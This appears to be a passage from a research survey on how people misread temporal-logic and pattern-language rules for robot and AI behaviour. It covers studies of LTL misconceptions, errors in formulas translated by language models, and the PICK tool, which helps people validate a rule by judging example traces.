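The symposium brought together leading researchers in finite-trace logics for AI, and eleven attendees said they knew the finite version specifically. The attendees made more errors than the students, but Greenman and colleagues warn against comparing percentages between groups because the number of questions changed. The higher error rate also doesn't show that the attendees knew less. They had 15 minutes on the first day of a conference, and only ten finished in that time, while the students did the questions as homework after a lecture. A reading or writing question also asked for two answers, one for each version of the logic, so a single misunderstanding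 could count twice. Even so, one in five of the attendees' descriptions was wrong, for formulas with two or three operators about three colored lights.

With finite traces, people also misunderstood how long a trace must be. The one-step trace {red} satisfies "*red* and not X *blue*", because X *blue* is false at the last step of a finite trace. However, the formula seems to require a second step at which blue is off. The formula G(*red* → X(not *red* and X *red*)) is a more serious case. It forbids red altogether, because each time red is on, it has to come on again two steps later, and a finite trace can't continue this pattern forever. People described the formula as red blinking on and off, and seven answers missed that it forbids red. A reviewer of rules inferred from demonstrations may well meet formulas of this kind.

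In the standard version, the same formula allows a trace in which red never comes on. Eight answers in the 2022 study also said the formula meant that red blinks forever. Greenman and colleagues suspected a kind of confirmation bias and thought people might have avoided the error if asked for one trace that satisfies the formula and one that doesn't.

### Judging traces that break the rule

Siu and colleagues reanalyzed the trace-matching answers from the 2022 study to see whether they showed the affirmation bias found in capture the flag. They compared the numbers of right and wrong answers separately for traces that satisfied the given formula and traces that didn't. Right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones in every case except the non-matching traces in round 4. Non-matching traces were also harder in round 2, where the ranges of right and wrong answers overlapped only for those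 traces.

A general lean toward "yes" would produce this pattern, but so could the misconceptions. Someone who reads "until" as weak until, or reads in an "eventually" that the formula lacks, accepts a trace that the formula forbids. Those two misconceptions account for 41 of the 64 identified errors in round 2 and 11 of the 14 in round 4. The test had only nine trace-matching questions, and Greenman and colleagues note that small changes to a trace might change the answers. A test with more questions on exclusive until, which makes people reject traces that the formula allows, might have shown a lean toward "no".

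A test that separates the two explanations would need non-matching traces that none of the known misconceptions would lead people to accept. *Artifact for Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (2024) makes the answers to the 2024 questions public, so anyone could repeat the reanalysis on them. Until then, the 2022 data only weakly support the affirmation bias.

### Older evidence from Z

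Research on Z, a notation for describing software, had already found people reading formal rules as if they were ordinary sentences. In a pilot study by Vinter and colleagues, every participant made the same mistake when translating a simple piece of Z into English, even though they were experienced software engineers who knew the study was about reasoning errors.

Larger experiments followed with 120 people who knew Z. One task gave the rule that if a nuclear reactor's coolant temperature is above its maximum, then the reported status is not "OK". Participants were told that the status was not "OK" and asked what followed about the temperature. Nothing follows, because the rule doesn't exclude other causes. In the hardest version of this type of question, up to 45% of a group concluded that the first half of the rule must be true. Up to 30% wrongly concluded from a false first half that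 the second half must be false. Almost everyone (98%) correctly inferred B from "if A then B" and A. Vinter and colleagues found that these errors corresponded closely to those psychologists had recorded with everyday language.

Someone who makes either error reads "if A then B" as also meaning "if B then A". They think the rule is stricter than it is, so they may approve one that is too loose.

Two formulas with the same meaning can also differ in difficulty. Vinter and colleagues fitted a model to the answers and applied it to a missile system. Given the rule "if the missile's position is not the target, the report is a miss" and a report of a hit, an expert should conclude that the missile is on target. The model predicts a 4.4% chance that the expert fails to do so, but only a 0.5% chance if the rule is "if the report is a hit, the position is the target". For a novice reading single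 letters instead of meaningful names, their figures imply a drop from about 40% to about 7%. These numbers are rough, because the model accounts for only 18% of the variation in answers. But they suggest that a program that infers rules could make the reviewer's job easier by choosing among equivalent formulas, as well as by keeping formulas short.

Meaningful names do not reliably help people. They helped in the experiment on "if" rules, but in the other experiments people did better on many tasks with abstract material.

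Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, reached a more optimistic conclusion after testing 25 students in Klagenfurt, Austria, who had been learning Z for about two months. The students answered 89% of questions about symbols correctly, 79% about "if" rules, and 63% about operations whose descriptions left some cases out. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer concluded that people with modest training generally understand "if", and that only an "if" nested inside another causes trouble (66% correct, compared with 83% for a single one). They present this as a partial challenge to Vinter and colleagues. But the group with abstract material in the earlier experiment also scored 79%, so the two papers' data differ less than their definitions of understanding.

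The 63% may be the most relevant figure for reviewers. In Z, a value that an operation's description doesn't constrain may become anything. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer think the students treated the description like a program, in which a variable keeps its value unless an instruction changes it. Some students in the 2022 LTL study similarly assumed, when writing formulas, that a light stayed as it was unless the formula changed it. In LTL, a formula that mentions the red light only at the first step allows it to be on or off at every later step.

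A reviewer with this habit is likely to miss what a rule doesn't forbid. "Eventually deliver" doesn't mention the wet floor, so a reviewer who assumes that unmentioned things will go on as usual has no reason to worry about it. The evidence that the habit is common comes from a few questions to students, but it fits with how people overlooked losing paths in capture the flag.

### From one trace to a whole rule

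Trace matching had the lowest error rate in every group of the 2024 study, and apparently in every round of the 2022 study. But it is also the task least like validation, because someone else has already chosen the trace. When people in the capture-the-flag study had to draw a path themselves, many of the paths broke the rule.

Translating a formula into English is closer to the reviewer's task, but the test formulas were much shorter than most rules. Suppose a rule has four parts, each as hard as the questions in the 2022 study, and a researcher has a 15% chance of misreading each one. If the errors were independent, the chance of reading the whole rule correctly would be 52% (0.85⁴). The errors are probably not independent, because someone who misunderstands "until" will misread it wherever it appears and may read everything else correctly. That would raise the chance of a perfect reading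 above 52%, but it would also make the remaining errors harder to catch, because rereading the rule would not correct them.

A second reviewer helps less than one might expect, because both reviewers may misread a formula in the same way. If half of all reviewers read "until" as weak until, as half of the round 2 class did, two reviewers chosen at random will both do so a quarter of the time. Vinter and colleagues warn that errors shared by several people may survive peer review. Greenman and colleagues add that a computer check can miss them too. If an engineer misunderstands an operator and builds the system to match, the system and the formula can be wrong in the same way, and the check will find no violation.

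Siu and colleagues compare their capture-the-flag results with the 2022 study and point out that an operator is more likely to check the rules a robot follows than to judge its paths one at a time. Their participants scored lower than those in the 2022 study, who matched traces, but some of the gap arises because Siu's participants chose from three answers instead of two and included people with no training. No study has given the same people both tests, so we can't tell how much of the remaining gap comes from misreading and how much from failing to imagine a bad path.

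### Training

Misconceptions should be easier to fix than a general difficulty with imagining bad behavior, because a teacher can identify the wrong belief and correct it. There is little evidence yet on how well this works for temporal logic.

The 2024 study tested an embedded systems class before and after a lecture on LTL. Errors fell from 27% to 20% in trace matching, from 48% to 39% in reading, and from 66% to 63% in writing. The second test was harder and included translating "until", which the first avoided, so the true improvement may be larger. But the number of people who answered fell from 31 to 24, so the improvement may be smaller if the weaker students dropped out.

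Longer training probably helps more. The students on the 2023 finite-trace course answered 92% of the standard LTL test correctly as homework after one lecture, but they were final-year or master's students who had chosen a course on self-programming agents. Siu and colleagues, summarizing Vinter's work on Z, report that short courses helped people read specifications but not interpret them correctly, and that years of experience best predicted accuracy.

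Greenman and colleagues cite education research suggesting that explaining a topic correctly is often not enough to remove a misconception. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free website, the LTL Tutor, that targets misconceptions. It generates a random formula, describes it in English, partly with fixed sentence patterns, and asks the learner to pick the matching formula from several. The wrong options come from the catalogue of misconceptions. If the right answer is G(*engine* → F *headlight*), one wrong option drops the "always" and another drops the "eventually", so a learner's wrong choice suggests which misconception they may have. The tutor also asks trace-matching questions and lets learners step through a trace to see which parts of the formula hold at each moment. A 2026 study reused people's wrong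 formulas as rival candidates for people to choose between.

When a learner picks a wrong option, the tutor shows a trace on which that option and the right answer differ. After at least five wrong answers, the tutor also shows a short text that states the learner's most likely misconception, explains why it is wrong and gives an example. It then asks more questions about the operators involved.

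By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% wrong. A missing "always" was the most common error, at 29% of wrong answers. These figures show what people find hard but don't measure what the tutor taught them, and the paper doesn't compare learners who used it with learners who didn't. The average user answered about nine questions, but at a 23% error rate it takes about 21 to get five wrong, so many users probably never saw the texts on misconceptions, the part of the design with the best support from education research.

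In their 2026 talk, Prasad and colleagues describe an analysis that estimates how users' chance of a correct answer changes with the number of questions they have answered, allowing for differences between students and between formulas. It can detect improvement on the tutor's own questions, but without a comparison group it can't separate the tutor's effect from that of the course many users were taking at the same time. It also doesn't test whether people get better at rejecting wrong rules.

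The tutor also has no exercises in translating formulas into English, the skill that reviewers use most. It omits them because a computer can't reliably mark free-form English answers and because people did fairly well in that direction in the 2022 study, where they misread between 15% and 24% of the formulas. That may be good enough for a student who will go on to use a verification tool, but a reviewer who misreads one short formula in six will approve some rules without knowing what they allow.

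## English paraphrases and fixed sentence patterns

A program that infers a rule can print it in English so that the reviewer doesn't have to read the operators G, F or U. But indented English text didn't raise accuracy in the 2023 capture-the-flag experiment, possibly because an English sentence can be ambiguous where a formula is precise.

### What a word-for-word paraphrase leaves open

Translated word for word, "Red U Green" becomes "red is on until green is on". The English is unclear about whether red must go off when green comes on, and whether green must ever come on. Under the formula, red may stay on, but green must eventually come on.

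Specialists also often leave out the second point when they explain "until" in English. *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic* (Czepa, Amiri and colleagues, 2019) defines "until" exactly, but its plain-language table explains only that the first condition must remain true at least until the second becomes true. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) uses nearly the same words. "At least" makes clear that red may stay on, but neither explanation mentions that green has to come on.

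A more careful paraphrase would be "green comes on at some step, red is on at every step before that, and red may be on or off from then on". This is accurate but takes 24 words to explain one operator. A rule with several nested operators would fill a paragraph, and the reviewer would still have to work out how its clauses combine.

Readers also add meaning that a sentence doesn't state. Gordon, in *Linguistic Theories Coincide with Misformalization in Temporal Logic*, gives the example "I got on my horse and I rode into the sunset". The word "and" doesn't specify an order, but readers take it to mean "and then". "The door will open when you approach" can describe one occasion or every occasion. The two readings need different LTL formulas, because the second needs an "always".

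Gordon reexamined the wrong formulas from the last two rounds of *Little Tricky Logic* and found that unstated meanings like these could explain 12 of the 15 mistakes by researchers and 12 of the 25 by students. He classified the mistakes by himself and counted any that an unstated meaning could even partly explain, so the true shares may be lower. These people were writing formulas from English, but someone reading a paraphrase has to interpret the same kind of English.

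"If" is a particular problem because paraphrases of rules use it so often. In *How Do Practitioners Interpret Conditionals in Requirements?*, Fischbach, Frattini and colleagues (2021) showed 12 conditional requirements to 104 people who work with software requirements. A typical conditional requirement is "If the system detects an error, an error message shall be shown". They asked what happens in each case when the condition is false. In 51% of answers, people said the sentence doesn't specify this. In 47%, they said the second event doesn't happen, which turns "if" into "if and only if".

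They also disagreed about timing. For one requirement, 34 people thought the two events happened together, 43 thought the second came immediately after the first, and 19 thought it came at some later point. More than half of the people chose the same combination of condition and timing for only two of the 12 requirements. Knowing the subject didn't help them agree, since they also split over sentences about an automatic car door. "While" caused much less confusion about timing than "if" or "when". Nearly all participants were not native English speakers, though Fischbach and colleagues point out that this is normal for people who read English requirements at work.

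These sentences did not translate a formula, so neither reading was wrong. When a sentence paraphrases a formula, however, reading its "if" as "if and only if" is an error. Some readers of Z made the same error, and it carries the same risk of approving a rule that is too loose.

### Patterns and scopes

One remedy is to limit the English to a small set of sentences, each with a fixed formula. Matthew Dwyer and colleagues published a catalogue of such specification patterns in 1999, and later pattern languages build on it. Four of the basic patterns are:

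| Pattern | Sentence | LTL formula |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | a never occurs | G not a |
| Existence | a occurs | F a |
| Response | a leads to b | G(a → F b) |
| Precedence | a precedes b | ((not b) U a) or (G not b) |

Each pattern also has a scope, the part of the trace where it applies. The scope can be the whole trace, everything before some event, everything after it, or the stretches between two events. For instance, "after the alarm, the door never opens" combines absence with an "after" scope.

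Patterns can separate requirements that "until" combines. The correct rule for the cup, "not wet until deliver", is equivalent to two pattern sentences, "delivering precedes being on the wet floor" and "delivering occurs". A reviewer who sees the two requirements separately is less likely to miss that the robot must deliver.

But two pattern sentences can sound alike and mean different things, such as "Before delivering, the robot is never on the wet floor" and "delivering precedes being on the wet floor". The first uses the absence pattern with a "before" scope, which in Dwyer's catalogue applies only if the delivery happens. A robot that crosses the wet floor and never delivers therefore satisfies the first sentence but violates the second. Few people would notice the difference without seeing the formulas.

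Czepa and colleagues, who compared patterns with LTL, miss a similar difference in their own paper. They present "(not activity 2) U activity 1" as a correct formula for the requirement that activity 2 must not happen unless activity 1 has already happened. The requirement allows a process in which neither activity happens, but the formula forbids it because it also requires activity 1 to happen eventually. The formula for the precedence pattern would have been correct.

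### Do patterns help?

*On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic* (Czepa and Zdun, 2020) reports two experiments with 216 participants. Each participant worked with one of three notations: LTL, patterns, or an event language in which a rule starts with a truth value and lists the events that change it. Participants saw a rule, a trace and a truth value, and decided whether the truth value was right. In both experiments, they did significantly better with patterns than with the other two notations, and better with the event language than with LTL. However, the task was to match rules to traces, not to validate a whole rule.

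Czepa and colleagues then tested writing. They randomly assigned 215 computer science students in Vienna to one of the three notations and gave them study material a week in advance. The students had up to 90 minutes to formalize five requirements about bank loans, surgery and lead paint. One requirement was that once someone has identified lead contamination, a certified renovator must be present during any cleaning until the renovation ends. Three experts graded the answers separately for correct notation and correct meaning. The average scores for meaning were:

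| Group | LTL | Event language | Patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's students | 28% | 38% | 50% |
| Master's students | 31% | 50% | 47% |
| Students from either course with a year or more of industry work | 31% | 44% | 49% |

Patterns had a large advantage over LTL. Czepa and colleagues measured it with Cliff's delta, the chance that a random member of one group outscores a random member of the other, minus the chance of the reverse. Delta was 0.69 among bachelor's students (about 84% minus 15%) and 0.56 among master's students. Patterns also had an advantage over the event language among bachelor's students (0.43), but the difference was not significant among master's students, only 17 of whom used patterns.

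Students using patterns still earned only about half of the marks for meaning. Students' confidence was also a poor guide to their scores. Master's students agreed that their answer was right in 46% of ratings with LTL, 44% with the event language and 51% with patterns, although those using LTL scored far lower than the others.

A reviewer only has to read a pattern sentence, which should be easier than choosing a pattern. But a program can offer such a sentence only for a rule that fits a pattern, and the pedestrian formula, with its two branches and five numbers, doesn't fit any.

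### When a pattern and its reader disagree

A sentence pattern has an exact formula behind it, but readers interpret the pattern's words in their everyday sense. In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues measured how often readers' interpretations match the formal meaning. They tested HanforPL, a pattern language for engineering requirements, on 36 people, mostly computer scientists and requirements engineers. Each person saw 17 pattern sentences with four timing diagrams for each, and decided whether each diagram satisfied the sentence. The researchers used a program to determine the correct answers.

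The 26 people with no training in the language got 75% right, and the 10 with some training got 79%. This difference was not significant. Guessing would have given 50%. Accuracy varied greatly between phrases, and the table shows results for diagrams that tested the points where readings differ.

| Phrase | Formal meaning | Common misreading | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "once R becomes satisfied" | R changes from off to on | Includes R being on from the start | 11–17% |
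| "then S holds afterwards" | S holds immediately afterwards | S may start later | 42–53% |
| "if R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second" | S may start at the same moment as R | S must start after R | 47% |
| "R holds after at most 1 second" | R then stays on permanently | R need only be on for a while | 53% |
| "if R holds, then S holds as well" | S may hold without R | S may not hold without R | 64% |

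The misreading of "becomes satisfied" could be dangerous. For example, the invented rule "once the alarm becomes active, the pump stays off for at least 10 seconds" doesn't cover a machine that starts up with its alarm already on, because the alarm never changed from off to on. The pump may run, although most readers would assume that the rule prevents it.

Fixed patterns also don't guarantee that a phrase has only one meaning. In HanforPL, "R holds after at most 1 second" requires R to stay on permanently, but "if Q holds, then R holds after at most 1 second" requires R to be on only for a while. Henkel and colleagues attribute the difference to an oversight when someone extended the language. They noticed it before their survey and left it in to see which meaning readers would expect. About 90% of answers were right for the conditional sentence and 53% for the other, so most readers expected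 the weaker meaning in the conditional sentence and about half expected it in the other.

Henkel and colleagues chose many diagrams to expose problem phrases, so the overall scores understate how well people read ordinary patterns. For the simplest pattern, "it is always the case that R holds", 99% of answers were right. They conclude that people can understand the language even without training, and propose adding words such as "immediately" and "persistently". These words should help, but they make the sentences longer, and the researchers haven't yet tested the new wording.

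Experience in formal logic correlated strongly with the number of right answers (0.65), while experience in requirements engineering did not correlate significantly. Designers of pattern languages want to reach people without logic training, but only six of the 36 participants had little or no such training. Only one of those six accepted that S may hold without R.

### Paraphrases by language models

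A simple program can turn a formula into English by replacing each operator with a set phrase. The result is often stiff, but any error in the formula will also appear in the English. A language model writes more natural sentences, but they are not guaranteed to match the formula.

Suppose someone tells a language model, "Keep off the wet floor until you have delivered the cup." The model writes the formula "eventually deliver" but explains it as "the robot stays off the wet floor until it delivers the cup". The explanation matches the instruction, so the person approves the rule. But the robot will follow the formula, which allows it to cross the wet floor first. The person could not have found the mistake by reading the explanation more carefully, because it only restates the instruction.

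People make the same mistake when they explain their own formulas. Fischbach and colleagues wrote the "only if" half of "if there is an error, show a message" as G(not *error* → not F *message*), in the notation used here. Their English version is that if the error does not occur, the message does not occur either, not even eventually. That is a reasonable statement of what they wanted, but the formula forbids the message from any step without an error onward, so a system that starts out working properly could never report a later error.

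Newcomb and Ochoa's experiment shows that a wrong formula from a language model can look plausible. They gave 15 requirements from real software documents to six models, mostly from 2025, and asked for a formula and a short explanation linking its parts to the text. Each model tried each requirement five times. Depending on the model, 63% to 83% of the formulas were right. Of the roughly 117 wrong ones, 32 left out part of the requirement, and 23 could be true even when the requirement was violated. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes.

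One requirement was that a system must allow manual override except during two special conditions, EMCON and HERO. Only about five of the 30 formulas for it were right, and four of the six models failed all five times. One model's formula amounts to "whenever automatic mode is on and neither EMCON nor HERO is active, allow manual override at the next step". It doesn't forbid override during EMCON, so a system that always allows override satisfies it. Newcomb and Ochoa warn that such formulas can look plausible at first.

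Even a faithful paraphrase might mislead readers in this case. In about half of the answers to Fischbach and colleagues' survey, respondents took "if" to mean "if and only if". A reader who did the same here would think the formula ruled out override during EMCON.

Newcomb and Ochoa propose that developers without logic training use the models' explanations to check the formulas, but they didn't test this. They judged all 450 formulas themselves, using their own reference formulas and checklists.

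Asking the user questions before writing the formula doesn't remove the risk either. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for vague or ambiguous wording in a requirement and asks the user to clarify it. In the paper's worked example, if a signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 between 10 and 150 seconds, the user wants another signal, x₂, to decrease for 30 seconds. The program asks how much x₂ should decrease and when the 30 seconds begin. The user answers that x₂ should decrease by 0.5, starting when x₁ first exceeds 0.2.

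The program then rewrites the requirement correctly in English, but the formula it produces, F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5), reflects neither answer. Its 30 seconds start at time zero instead of when x₁ exceeds 0.2, and it requires x₂ to stay below 0.5 instead of decreasing by 0.5. If x₁ first exceeds 0.2 at 100 seconds, the formula places no limit on x₂ from then on. A user who approved the clarified English would have approved a different rule from the one in the formula.

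*ClarifySTL* also translates candidate formulas back into English to find possible ambiguities. Two people with STL experience compared these descriptions with the formulas and judged that 91% to 95% kept the overall meaning, depending on the language model. The other 5% to 9% misrepresented their formulas, and a reviewer couldn't spot these errors from the English alone.

Some systems have a machine make the comparison. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) translates each formula back into English, and an automated judge scores how well the translation matches the original request. The system withholds formulas that score too low. In one example, the back-translation applied a time window to the whole rule, and the judge gave it 40 out of 100 for time constraints. This check can catch errors that appear in the back-translation. *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* calls formulas that are valid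 in form but wrong in meaning "silent failures", and if the back-translation corrected such a formula's meaning, the judge would miss the error too.

### Confirming a rule piece by piece

Another approach is to ask the user about parts of a rule. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to split a sentence into fragments and show the piece of formula that matches each one. For "whenever a holds, b holds as well", the model wrote G(a and b), which requires both to hold at every step. After the piece for "b holds as well" was changed to "→ b", the model produced the right formula. Users can add, edit or delete pieces, and the system repeats the translation until they approve the result.

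The "user study" by Cosler and colleagues consisted of collecting 36 sentences that five experts thought would be hard to translate. The model got 16 right at first and 31 after at most three rounds of corrections per sentence. Cosler and colleagues made the corrections themselves, and they already had the experts' intended formulas. The result therefore shows that editing pieces can repair a formula when somebody knows it is wrong, but not that a user would notice the error.

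Some of the experts' formulas are doubtful. For example, the experts paired the sentence "not a holds at most two timestamps" with a formula that means "at some point, a holds at two steps in a row". A trace in which a holds only for the first two steps satisfies this formula, even though "not a" then holds forever. This is one of the five sentences that the system never translated as the experts wanted.

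Checking pieces separately can also miss errors in how they fit together. The paper's main example is a requirement that, globally, two grants do not hold at the same time "until it is allowed". The system correctly matches "do not hold at the same time" to "not (g0 and g1)". The full formula, which Cosler and colleagues call correct, is G((not (g0 and g1)) U *allowed*). Because the "always" (G) applies to the whole "until" (U), the formula requires permission to keep recurring forever, and allows both grants together only at steps when permission holds. Someone who wrote the English sentence might have meant that a single permission is enough, or that permission may never come.

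Missing parentheses can cause the same trouble. One example that *nl2spec* gives its language model translates "Every request r is eventually followed by a grant g" as G r → F g. By the usual convention, G applies only to r, so the formula means "if there is a request at every step, there is a grant at some step". A run with one request and no grants would satisfy it. Each piece of the accompanying explanation is sensible, so a user confirming the pieces one at a time would have no reason to object.

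### The missing experiment

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often people notice that a rule is wrong by reading a language model's paraphrase of it. Ye and Yin's user study came closest, but it recorded which rules people accepted, not how often those rules were wrong. Gordon thinks people will find reviewing machine-written formulas about as hard as writing their own, but calls this a reasonable assumption.

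In a simple experiment, researchers could take rules with known faults, pair some with a language model's paraphrase and others with a fixed template's, and count how many faults people catch with each. They would also need to include correct rules, since a person who rejects every rule would catch every fault.

Until someone runs it, two steps can make a paraphrase less likely to repeat the instruction. The model that writes the paraphrase could see only the formula, in a separate session, so that it couldn't copy the original request. The program could also replace names such as "request" and "response" with letters, which would make the intended meaning harder for the model to guess, and put the names back afterwards. These steps would make the English more faithful to the formula, but the reader would still have to interpret "until" and "if".

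## Judging example behaviors chosen to tell rival rules apart

A person judging an example behavior only has to decide whether they would accept what the robot does, without interpreting "until" or "if". A program with several candidate rules can choose the example by computing a trace that some candidates allow and others forbid. Either answer is then evidence against at least one candidate.

Such a trace, called a distinguishing example, supplies what reviewers in capture the flag had to think of themselves. It is also more useful than a random example, which every candidate rule may well allow.

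### How PICK works

Prasad and colleagues built their tool, PICK (Pairwise Iterative-Choice Knockout), on this idea. The person describes what they want in English, and a language model turns the description into several candidate rules, usually about four. PICK can also create candidates by altering an existing one. Some of these changes mimic known misconceptions, such as leaving out an "always". PICK then groups candidates that have the same meaning, so that nobody has to choose between two ways of writing the same rule.

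Next, the tool looks for traces that satisfy one candidate and violate another. This is the "rule and not intent" query again, with a second candidate in place of the unwritten intent. PICK shows two traces at a time because research on learning suggests that people notice differences more easily when they see examples side by side. The person answers "accept", "reject" or "unsure" for each trace.

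When the person accepts a trace, every candidate that allows it gets an upvote and every candidate that forbids it gets a downvote. When the person rejects a trace, every candidate that allows it gets a downvote, but the ones that forbid it get no upvote. Prasad and colleagues left out that upvote so that a candidate can't win only because the person disliked everything else. An answer of "unsure" changes no votes.

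Two downvotes eliminate a candidate. In early trials, one downvote was enough, and large shares of participants eliminated every candidate. Requiring two reduced those shares by an average of 27%. The last remaining candidate wins if it has at least one upvote, though the published studies required at least four.

PICK can also end with no candidates. The person may have misjudged a trace, the language model may never have produced the right rule, or the person may not have decided what they want. The person can change earlier answers or rewrite the description. If they rewrite it, PICK applies the old answers to the new candidates.

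Suppose the candidates are the three rules for the cup robot, and the person still wants the robot to avoid wet floor until the delivery, with no restriction afterwards. The table gives each candidate's running total of upvotes and downvotes.

| Trace | Answer | Eventually deliver | Not wet until deliver | Never wet, and eventually deliver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wet, deliver, neither | Reject | 0 up, 1 down | 0 up, 0 down | 0 up, 0 down |
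| deliver, wet, neither | Accept | 1 up, 1 down | 1 up, 0 down | 0 up, 1 down |
| neither, wet, deliver | Reject | 1 up, 2 down | 1 up, 0 down | 0 up, 1 down |
| neither, deliver, wet | Accept | 2 up, 2 down | 2 up, 0 down | 0 up, 2 down |

The third answer eliminates the loose rule and the fourth eliminates the strict rule, leaving the correct rule. The studies required four upvotes, so the person would need to accept two more traces, which would take about eight answers in all. The tool shows the robot crossing the wet floor, so the person never has to imagine it.

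PICK is less reliable if the language model never proposed the correct rule. If the only candidates are the loose and strict rules, the person should end up with neither. But if the first two distinguishing traces both show the robot crossing the wet floor before it delivers, the person rejects both traces, which eliminates the loose rule. The strict rule then needs only one accepted trace to win, such as an ordinary delivery over dry floor. If both traces show the robot crossing afterwards, the person accepts them and the loose rule wins. The two rules disagree on 12 three-step traces, six of each kind. If the tool chose among these at random, the first two would be of the same kind 45% of the time, and a wrong rule would win. Requiring four upvotes gives the person more chances to eliminate the surviving rule.

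### Text patterns and access rules

Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid online studies. Two of their three studies did not involve time. One used regular expressions, patterns that define which strings of text to accept, such as valid dates. The other used access-control policies, which are rules for who may do what to which documents.

In both studies, one group of 50 people chose from a list of four candidates and could also answer that none was right. A second group of 50 judged examples while seeing the list, and a third judged examples without it. The table shows how many people in each group reached the right result, which for the calendar dates meant concluding that no candidate was correct.

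| Problem | Chose from the list | Judged examples, list shown | Judged examples, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words made of a's and b's | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| 24-hour times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Calendar dates (no correct candidate) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Policy for financial and legal documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Policy for a gradebook | 46% | 68% | 66% |
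| Policy for firewalls and servers | 46% | 60% | 64% |

People who judged examples did better than the list group on almost every problem, but the size of the gain varied. Eight of the 14 comparisons were statistically significant at the 0.05 threshold. If the threshold is divided by 14 to account for the number of tests, only four remain significant, all on the a-and-b words and the dates.

The a-and-b problem shows why examples can help. The words had to have at least two letters, with a b in every even position. Nineteen of the 50 people choosing from the list picked a pattern that accepts only words of even length. The word "aba" exposes the mistake, because it fits the description but not the pattern. Even among the 13 people in the list group who said they regularly used regular expressions, none got both this problem and the dates problem right.

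For the dates, people who judged examples were far more likely to find that every candidate was wrong. This result is the closest to a reviewer's job, but the scoring inflates it, because someone who answered by flipping a coin would usually score as correct. They would downvote each candidate half the time, whether or not it allowed the trace, and would usually eliminate all four before any collected four upvotes. Most participants can't have been this careless, because the same groups found the right candidate in 58% to 84% of cases on the other three patterns. But some of the 66% to 70% may have been right by accident.

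In the access-control study, a language model wrote each correct policy, and the researchers reviewed it and made three wrong versions: one too loose, one too strict, and one both. People who chose a wrong policy from the list mostly chose the one that was only too loose or the one that was only too strict. People who judged examples were two to four times as likely as the list group to eliminate every policy, including the correct one. The researchers didn't test whether this difference was significant, because they hadn't planned the comparison. Prasad and colleagues see an advantage in eliminating every policy, since a person left with none knows that something is wrong, while a person with a subtly wrong policy may not find out for a long time.

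Showing the candidates beside the examples made no measurable difference, but with 50 people per group, the study could easily have missed a gap of 20 percentage points on any one problem. In each of the two groups that judged regular-expression examples, 44 of 50 people said that seeing the candidates was or would be useful.

### Temporal logic

For the LTL study, Prasad and colleagues reused three writing questions from the two surveys of LTL misconceptions. Each question described the behavior of a panel of colored lights:

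- Red is on in exactly one state, not necessarily the first.
- Red is on for zero or more states, then turns off and stays off.
- Whenever red is on, blue is on then or at some later point.

The candidates were the formulas that people with LTL training had written in those surveys: nine for the first question, seven for the second and three for the third. Each set included a correct formula. The 50 new participants had programming experience and some familiarity with "and", "or" and "not", but "essentially no knowledge of LTL", as Prasad and colleagues put it in their talk. They read the English sentence, looked at pictures of traces and accepted or rejected them, without ever seeing a formula.

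The novices reached the correct formula in 56% of cases (84 of 150). The trained people wrote a correct formula in 43% of cases in the first survey (104 of 240) and 44% in the second (59 of 134). A further test on the pooled results supported the claim that the novices were at most ten percentage points worse than either trained group.

The novices' lead came mostly from one question, "exactly one state", where their odds of a correct result were about 6.3 times higher than the trained people's. No other question showed a significant difference. If the earlier answers were spread evenly over the three questions, both groups did about equally well on the other two.

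The exception makes sense because a person shown a trace with the red light on twice only has to count the times it is on, whereas writing the formula requires remembering to rule out an earlier red light, which trained people often forgot to do.

The comparison with the earlier groups is weaker than the percentages make it look, because those groups had to write a formula from scratch, while the novices always had a correct one among their candidates. Choosing at random from the three lists would succeed about 20% of the time on average. The study had no group that chose LTL formulas from a list, and no trained people who judged traces. The novices' advantage could therefore come from seeing examples, being given candidates, or both. Prasad and colleagues didn't test whether showing the formulas helps with LTL, since their participants couldn't read them.

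The study supports the narrower claim that people who can't read a temporal logic formula can often select the right one if it is already among the candidates.

The participants also worked from a given sentence rather than from their own intention. This made the task easier in one way, because the sentence contains every condition that matters, but people can misread a sentence. The second question, for example, counts a trace as correct even if red never comes on, since "zero or more states" includes zero. Someone who thinks a light can't "turn off" unless it was on would reject that trace. A person checking a rule for their own robot would know what they meant, but might never have considered such a case.

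### How mistakes add up

People ended with a wrong formula or none in 66 of the 150 LTL cases (44%). The voting rule can explain much of this, even if people judged most traces correctly.

Every mistaken answer gives the correct rule a downvote, whether the person rejects a trace that the rule allows or accepts one that it forbids. Two mistakes anywhere in the process therefore eliminate the correct rule, unless the person goes back and changes an answer.

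The number of answers matters for this reason. People who reached the correct formula needed a median of 8 answers for the question with three candidates, 16 for the one with seven, and 14 for the one with nine. Suppose a person misjudges 12% of traces and the mistakes are independent. If the error rate is e and the person gives k answers, the chance of making no more than one mistake is

(1 − e)^k + k·e·(1 − e)^(k−1)

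This gives 75% for 8 answers, 41% for 16 and 49% for 14. The average, 55%, is almost exactly the accuracy in the study. The model is crude because the number of answers depends partly on the mistakes, but it suggests that someone who judges seven out of eight traces correctly can still eliminate the right rule almost half the time.

Raising the limit to three downvotes would help only slightly, because eliminating the wrong candidates would also take more answers, which leaves more room for mistakes. If the number of answers grew from 14 to 21, the chance of keeping the correct rule would rise from 49% to only 53%. Reducing the error rate would help more. At a 5% error rate, a person giving 14 answers under the existing limit would keep the correct rule 85% of the time.

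The medians are lower, at 8, 10 and 13, when they include people who reached a wrong result. On the second question the median falls from 16 to 10, so those people tended to finish early, and a short session does not mean the rule was easy to confirm.

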